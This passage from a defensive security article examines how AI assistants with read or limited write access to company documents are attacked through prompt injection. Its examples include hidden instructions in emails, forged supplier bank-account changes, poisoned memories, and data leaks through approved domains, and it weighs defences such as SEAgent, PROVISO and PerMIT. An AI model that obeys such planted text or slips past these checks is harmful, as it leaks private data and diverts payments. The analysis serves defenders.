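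With the strongest version of the attack, an agent running GPT-4o sent a phishing link to every contact in 98% of runs, but it ran a program that copied the user's login keys in only 2%. When the researchers divided the work among several agents, the key theft succeeded in 80% of runs. They suggest this was because the agent running the program saw only another agent's request, not the email behind it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist injections better, but the difference between 2% and 80% shows that a model's resistance in one system may not carry over to another.

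A read-only token for the drive does not prevent any of these actions. The emails can also carry self-spreading instructions to other assistants. A stolen login key may even let the attacker write to the document store, although the agent never could. The company should therefore remove passwords and tokens from old tickets before indexing them.

### Who can add documents

Every attack described here begins with text that somebody else has put where the agent will read it. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a document, and they leave open whether a real system allows it. For the help assistant, the answer differs by source:

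| Source | Who can add text | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy handbook | Policy owners, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Keep the list of editors short and have a second person check changes |
| Employees' notes | Every employee | Rank notes below the handbook |
| Tickets | Customers and staff | Label the customer's words as unverified |
| Supplier mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Index only mail from suppliers already on the company's list |
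| Pages from public websites | Anyone who can publish there | Choose the sites individually, or leave them out |

Other agents belong in this list too. If a second assistant can edit the notes, an attacker can use it to mislead the help assistant, even when the help assistant can only read them.

Stricter rules make the index safer but less useful, and they don't help if an attacker takes over a known supplier's account. Park and colleagues describe the same conflict for security agents, which need outside information most when a flaw is new and few reliable sources exist. Links to the original documents also help, because Maria can see that the 90-day limit comes from an email and not the handbook.

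### Whether read-only access gives false comfort

The label "read-only" may make people careless. Suppose harmful edits would cost the company an average of €10,000 a year and leaks €30,000. Removing write access saves the €10,000. But if the administrator then decides the assistant is safe and lets it read many more confidential files, the expected cost of leaks might double, leaving the company €20,000 a year worse off than before.

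In this example the loss comes from the decision to let the assistant read more. Keeping write access would not have made the extra files any safer. The company would do best to deny write access and also leave the confidential files out, because each measure addresses a different harm:

| Harm | Deny write access | Block outgoing routes | Restrict who can add documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the store | Prevents it | No effect | Makes attacks rarer, but not mistakes |
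| An outsider receives private data | No effect on most routes | Prevents it if no route remains | Makes it rarer |
| The agent repeats a false document | No effect | No effect | Makes it rarer |
| The agent misuses another tool | No effect unless the tool writes to the store | Stops tools that send data out | Makes attacks rarer, but not mistakes |

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers, so the protection is partial, like that of a read-only token. Willison considers outgoing communication the easiest condition to remove, since an assistant without private data or outside documents would be much less useful.

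A list of approved domains is a weak way to stop a read-only agent from sending data to outsiders. EchoLeak and the Claude Cowork attack both sent data through a domain on such a list. In 2025, Salesforce's Agentforce was also vulnerable because its list included an expired domain, which researchers bought. Whoever draws up such a list has to check whether a service on any approved domain could pass data to an outsider, as well as whether the company trusts the domain's owner.

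The help assistant doesn't need outgoing communication. The application can display its answers as text, load no images, and allow links only to documents in the company's own drive. The assistant would have no tools for opening web pages or sending email. An attacker could still try to get data out through Maria, for example by planting an email that leads the assistant to tell her the supplier needs a copy of its contract sent to a new address.

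## Ways to let an agent write within limits

Some jobs require writing. The company might want the help assistant to keep supplier records up to date as well as answer questions. Suppose an email in the laptop supplier's name asks the company to change the bank account in its record from one ending in 4471 to one ending in 8820. The email could be any of these:

- a genuine request from a supplier that has changed banks
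- a forged request, in which an attacker poses as the supplier and gives their own account, and Maria asks the assistant to deal with it
- a hidden instruction below the signature of an email about deliveries, which the assistant reads when Maria asks for a delivery date

A good design lets the company make the genuine change and stops both the forged request and the hidden instruction. The hidden instruction is easier to stop, because Maria never asked for a change. The forged request can be identical to the genuine one apart from the account number, so the text of the email may not show which is which.

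### A private notes area

The most limited form of write access lets the assistant save only its own notes, stored separately for each user. It could note where it found a return limit, for example. Each user's searches cover the shared documents and the notes from that user's own sessions, so a false note from one of Maria's sessions can mislead only Maria.

The agent's notes can be stored as rows in a database table, using a role that can only add and read notes. The application fills in the user's name from the login. The ingestion process's credential should not have permission to read the table. Configuring ingestion to skip a particular folder also works, but the exclusion can fail if someone moves the folder.

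If the assistant can write only to its notes, none of the three emails changes the supplier record. But the forged request can still lead it to note that "the supplier's account ends in 8820" and repeat it to Maria two weeks later, so errors can feed back on a small scale. It helps to store the source with each note ("an email of March 3 gives a new account") and to delete notes after a month. An employee still has to make the genuine change by hand.

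### Proposed edits

The assistant can also prepare a change for an employee to accept. Its credential lets it add entries to a queue of proposals but not edit the record. Each entry contains the supplier, the field, the current and proposed values, a link to the email, and Maria's request.

When an employee accepts the proposal, a separate program makes the change with its own credential. The program has to use the stored value, because a model might produce a different one if it wrote the change again. It also has to check that the record still contains the original value, 4471. Otherwise it could overwrite a correction that a colleague made while the proposal was waiting.

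A reviewer has a good chance of catching the hidden instruction, since Maria asked for a delivery date and the proposal changes a bank account. The forged request is harder to catch because the reviewer sees the same convincing email as the assistant and has no more information. To catch it, someone has to phone the supplier on the number already in the record. The assistant must not be able to change that number without the same check, or an attacker could have it changed first.

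Reviewers may also stop paying attention when nearly every proposal is good. Suppose the assistant proposes 30 edits a day, or 7,500 in a year of 250 working days, and three of those 7,500 are fraudulent. A reviewer then sees 2,499 good proposals for every bad one and, at 20 seconds each, spends about 42 hours a year checking them.

There is little evidence on how much this approval fatigue matters for agents. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, list overwhelmed reviewers as a threat and suggest grouping requests and adjusting approvals to the risk. They didn't measure how often a busy reviewer accepts a bad request. In their test, stricter rules added to the interruptions, blocking or holding up 46 of 1,094 legitimate actions, compared with 23 under a simpler system. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume is a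 single case, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. A company could measure its own rate by planting harmless false proposals in the queue and counting how many its employees accept.

It can also reserve the thorough check for fields where a mistake is expensive. Phoning about all 7,500 proposals, at ten minutes each, would take 1,250 hours a year. If only 60 change a bank account, phoning about those takes ten hours. The genuine supplier may have to wait a day or two for the change, which is usually acceptable for bank details but would not be for every ticket.

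### A writable copy

Tiger Data advises customers to try risky changes on a fork, an isolated copy of a database that an agent may change and the customer can discard. This suits larger jobs, such as putting the phone numbers of 400 suppliers into one format. The agent edits the fork, and a program lists every difference from the original. If the list shows 400 changed phone numbers and one changed bank account, the program can reject the bank change because the job covers only the phone column. But a false phone number among the 400 would pass this check, and an employee might later call it to confirm a bank change.

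Discarding a fork is easy, but moving its changes back takes more care because colleagues keep editing the original. For each field, a merge program has to compare three values:

| When the fork was made | In the fork | In the original now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 8820 | 4471 | Use 8820, if the reviewer accepts it |
| 4471 | 4471 | 5093 | Keep 5093 |
| 4471 | 8820 | 5093 | Merge conflict: an employee has to decide |

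Replacing the original with the fork would erase a colleague's 5093. Merging field by field can also go wrong, even when no edits conflict. If a colleague changes the name of the bank while the assistant changes the account number, the merged record pairs an account with the wrong bank. The merge program can avoid this by treating all the bank fields as one unit.

An administrator could instead run the reviewed commands again on the live database. Tiger Data recommends allowing writes there only deliberately and for a specific change. Even then, a command that reformats every phone number without a country code might match 412 suppliers on the live database, more than it did on the fork, if colleagues have added some since. Each fork also costs money and creates another copy of private data that the company has to protect.

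### Versioned records and delayed deletion

In a versioned store, an edit adds a new version and keeps the old ones. An append-only store has no operation for changing or removing an entry. If the assistant saves 8820, the record's history still contains 4471, along with the time of the edit and the identity that made it. A store can also delay deletions for a waiting period, as Railway now does. These measures protect the record only if the assistant's credential can't remove old versions or shorten the waiting period.

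Restoring the old number doesn't recover money already paid. If the company pays this supplier €20,000 a month and discovers the forgery after three payments, it has sent €60,000 to the attacker. The payment program should therefore use the latest approved version of the record, even if a newer, unapproved version exists.

The company can add a delay before a new account number takes effect. If it waits five working days and notifies the supplier at the address already on file, a supplier that hasn't changed banks has time to object. The delay also applies to real changes, so a payment due that week may go to an account the supplier has closed.

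Ingestion also has to index only the approved version, or a search may return both account numbers. Because a company may have to delete personal data on request, a long waiting period before deletion is often more practical than a store that never allows it.

### A reader and a separate writer

The company can divide the job between a model that reads the email and an ordinary program that edits the record. The model has no tools for writing to records. It fills in a form with the supplier's identifier, the new account number and a link to the email. The program accepts only these fields, and checks that the supplier exists and that the account number has a valid format before changing the number.

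If Z is the set of forms that the writer accepts and w(z) is the change it makes for form z, a prompt injection in the email can cause only the changes in

{w(z) : z ∈ Z}

This set includes changing the account to 8820, because the writer is meant to make such changes, but not deleting the record or sharing the salary files. The format check doesn't help, since the attacker's account is real. The hidden instruction fails if the reader fills in forms only when Maria asks for a bank change, but it too can work if the reader processes every incoming email automatically.

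*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a second model, which has no tools, extracts values from text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a line with a different ID to that message. CaMeL followed its plan exactly, reading the message and granting access, but it gave access to the attacker.

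*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm, which might have given the homeowner a chance to notice the unfamiliar ID. It also cites a benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Fixed plans and fixed forms work badly when the next step depends on what a document says. If the supplier's email says that the new account applies only to invoices after June 1, a form without a date field loses that condition. A free-text field would preserve it, but the email's author could use that field to pass instructions to any model that reads the form.

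### Separate conditions for reading and writing

A company can also have a program check the circumstances of each request. Tripathi and colleagues give one set of conditions for retrieving a document and another for saving something to an agent's memory:

| | Retrieving document d | Saving memory m |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Within the agent's limit | Within the agent's limit |
| User | On the access list for d | Owner of m |
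| Subject area | scope(d) ∩ Θ ≠ ∅ | scope(m) ⊆ Θ |
| Further conditions | The purpose is allowed | m expires in time, and a filter finds nothing to remove |

Θ is the set of subject areas open to the agent. The agent may read a document if any of its subjects are in Θ, but may save a memory only if all of its subjects are. An agent limited to purchasing may therefore read a file about purchasing and personnel, but may not save a note that covers both.

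The conditions for saving nearly describe a private notes area, and none of them refers to what the agent has read. A note that the supplier's account ends in 8820 could satisfy them all, because it isn't too confidential, belongs to Maria, concerns purchasing, expires in a month, and contains no suspicious wording.

Editing the supplier record is a tool call, which must pass more checks. The user's role, the agent's tool list, and the rules on data and budget must all permit the call, and a person must approve it if any rule requires that. When one agent passes a job to another, the second agent may use only the tools that both have, and any approval requirement still applies. The "algebra" in the title refers to how sets of rules combine. Combining two sets can only narrow what an agent may do and can't remove an obligation.

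Tripathi and colleagues tested the system on 1,936 actions that they had assembled, of which 842 were unsafe. Compared with ordinary user roles plus a list of allowed tools, the system reduced the number of unsafe actions that went ahead unhindered from 277 (32.9%) to 44 (5.2%), but task completion fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. The system stopped or restricted the other 798 unsafe actions, but it held 121 of these for approval, and a reviewer could still wrongly approve them. Seven of 86 attempts to save poisoned memories got through because the filter looked for exact wording and missed harmful meaning.

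The guarantees assume that the labels are right. Let c be the true facts about a request, such as who made it and how confidential the data is, and ĉ the facts that the program has. Then

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(ĉ ≠ c) + P(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = c)

The algebra covers only the last term. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the failures in their test to wrong or missing facts, such as a mislabelled document. But the forged request can succeed even with perfect labels, because no condition requires the account number to be correct.

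### Rules based on what the agent has read

Like Biba's low-water-mark rule, SEAgent, a system built by Ji and colleagues, takes into account what an agent has read. It uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that agents can't override. The administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent records in a graph which results have reached which agents, and it checks the graph against its rules before each tool call. One rule denies any moderately or highly sensitive write if the graph has a path to it from an outside source of unchecked content.

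For the supplier's email, the path runs from the mailbox through the assistant to the tool that edits the record. SEAgent denies the edit for all three emails. This blocks the forged request, which gets past the conditions for saving a memory, but it also blocks the genuine request.

Another rule gives each document collection a single label. An index that mixes the policy handbook with suppliers' emails must therefore be labeled untrustworthy. Searching that index then blocks later edits, even if the search returns only handbook pages. Keeping internal and outside documents in separate indexes would avoid this.

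After each of the user's requests, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context. When a later request needs an earlier result, a memory component retrieves the original text and restores its source in the graph.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions hidden in simulated bank, travel, chat and office data. Attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. An agent that refused every sensitive write could also score very well, so the effect on ordinary tasks matters as much. They measured this effect on another benchmark, API-Bank, using 214 tasks and no attackers. The share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. On tasks that required two tools it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, and the results don't show whether the rules or the memory component caused the drop.

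In a reworked version of the same tasks, the rules wrongly blocked only two. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would unblock such tasks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let through any instruction someone planted there.

SEAgent relies on trustworthy tools and correct labels, and the labels don't change while the agent runs. A rule can also require the user's approval instead of denying the call. The user may choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. Someone tired of approving supplier edits could remove the protection from all such edits with one click. The rules in the test only denied calls, so the results don't cover this risk.

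### Judging each value by its source

SEAgent's rule blocks a whole action because of where some of its content came from. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose checking the source of each part of the action separately. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, and the invoice contains a line asking for payment to account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. An action is acceptable if the user's and company's specifications authorize the operation and its target, and the remaining values come from those specifications or from what the agent has read.

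This rule blocks the hidden instruction because Maria asked for no edit. It allows the forged request because she authorized an edit (the operation) to this supplier's record (the target), and the remaining values, including the new account number, may come from the email. In a payment, the same number would count as the target. A company could close this gap by treating bank accounts as targets in every operation, but Maria would then have to supply the number herself, and the assistant would save her little work.

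PROVISO uses a small neural network to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, such as a refusal, instead of applying the rule directly. The network learns from past outcomes. In the AgentDojo test, two versions of an agent each carried out the whole task in a restored copy of the environment, and the network chose between the two attempts. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 2,516 runs (0.28%). The agent completed the user's task in 85.4% of those runs and in 87.6% of 97 runs without an attack.

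Yan and colleagues did not include an unprotected agent in this comparison. Both versions already had defences against prompt injection, which probably account for most of the low attack rate. Always taking the default version's attempt would have completed the task safely in 82.1% of the attacked runs, and always taking the other's in 80.8%. Using the network to choose between them raised this to 85.3%, so its main contribution was a gain of about three percentage points over the default version.

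PROVISO reduced an agent's average harm score from 30.8 to 0.7 in tests where the harmful requests came from the user. The agent completed 48 of 80 harmless tasks with or without PROVISO. These results give little evidence of how well PROVISO protects against hostile emails.

A simulated payment task is closer to the supplier's email. In a quarter of its 4,096 cases, the files the agent read contradicted what the user had authorized. The agent made the correct transfer 88.5% of the time and an unsafe one 0.37% of the time. It's less clear how much the network relies on the source of each value. In a test on malicious add-on packages, removing the source labels lowered the score by only half a point out of 100.

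The network needs training on labelled outcomes for each new setting. Making two attempts also takes more computation and requires a copy of the environment where they can run safely. Yan and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about PROVISO, and they recommend using it alongside permission controls and human confirmation.

### Confirming the exact value

PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues designed to protect an agent's long-term memory, combines a reader with a confirmation step. The reader has no tools and searches untrusted text, such as stored emails. A protected model plans the work and calls the tools but doesn't see that text. It receives a handle, a meaningless name such as "h7" for the value the reader found. If it uses the handle in a sensitive tool call, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and waits for confirmation.

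The hidden instruction never reaches the protected model, so it can't make the model edit the record. For the forged request, the gate shows Maria the number ending in 8820 and the email it came from. If she confirms it, the attacker's account goes into the record. Jiang and colleagues state that trust here "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

They prove two properties. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or confirmed for that tool. And if two runs differ only in hidden untrusted text, then

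DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

where DT(ρ) is everything displayed to the user in run ρ, together with the user's decisions, and Beh(ρ) is everything the protected model does. Hostile text can therefore change the model's behaviour only by changing something that the user could see. A proof-checking program, Lean 4, verified the core of both proofs for a single user. The proofs hold however gullible the model is, but they assume that the display is accurate, that the source labels are right, and that the agent reaches its memory only through PerMIT.

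A confirmation covers one value for one tool, and the agent may reuse it even when the other values in the call change. Once Maria has confirmed account 8820 for the laptop supplier, the agent could enter it for another supplier without asking her again. A developer could prevent this by having the tool take the supplier and the account as one combined value.

The test, Trojan Hippo, plants hostile text in an agent's memory through one tool call, and the text takes effect only in a later session. No attack succeeded when the agent's own model or a small separate model confirmed writes, and Jiang and colleagues report that the memory remained useful. Because software made these decisions, the result doesn't show how well a person would do after many requests in a day.

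PerMIT can reduce confirmation requests by sharing confirmations among users. Once enough users have confirmed an item for a tool, others may use it without being asked, and a rejection can send the item to a panel of later users. Suppose the company requires five confirmations, and each employee has a 10% chance of accepting a false account number. If their mistakes were independent, all five would accept it one time in 100,000. But if they all rely on the same convincing email, the chance that all five accept it could be close to 10%.

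### Choosing a design

To choose between these designs, a company can ask whether it could reverse the consequences of a bad write, which people or programs would rely on the result, and where the content came from. A colleague might notice that a number in a record had changed, but a payment program would act on the false number every month.

| Write | Can the company reverse the consequences? | Who relies on it | Source of the content | Suitable design |
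|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note how Maria likes her answers | Yes | Maria | Maria | Private notes |
| Correct a typo in the handbook | Yes | All employees | The assistant | Proposed edit in a versioned store |
| Reformat 400 phone numbers | Mostly | Purchasing staff | Existing records | Writable copy, with an automatic check of the columns |
| Enter a delivery date from an email | Mostly | Purchasing staff | An outsider | Separate writer with a date field, plus a link to the email |
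| Change a supplier's bank account | Not once payments have gone out | The payment program | An outsider | Proposed edit, a phone call and a delay |
| Share a file outside the company | No | Outsiders | Varies | No tool for the assistant; an employee does it |

If the answers point to different designs, the company should follow the most worrying answer. For example, a delivery date is easy to correct, but if a program automatically cancels late orders, the company could lose a shipment because of a false date, so a reviewer should approve the change.

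For the bank account, the acceptance screen can hide the proposed number and require the employee to type in the one the supplier gives over the phone. The program then changes the record only if the two numbers match. An "accept" button alone isn't enough, because a tired employee can click it without phoning anyone.
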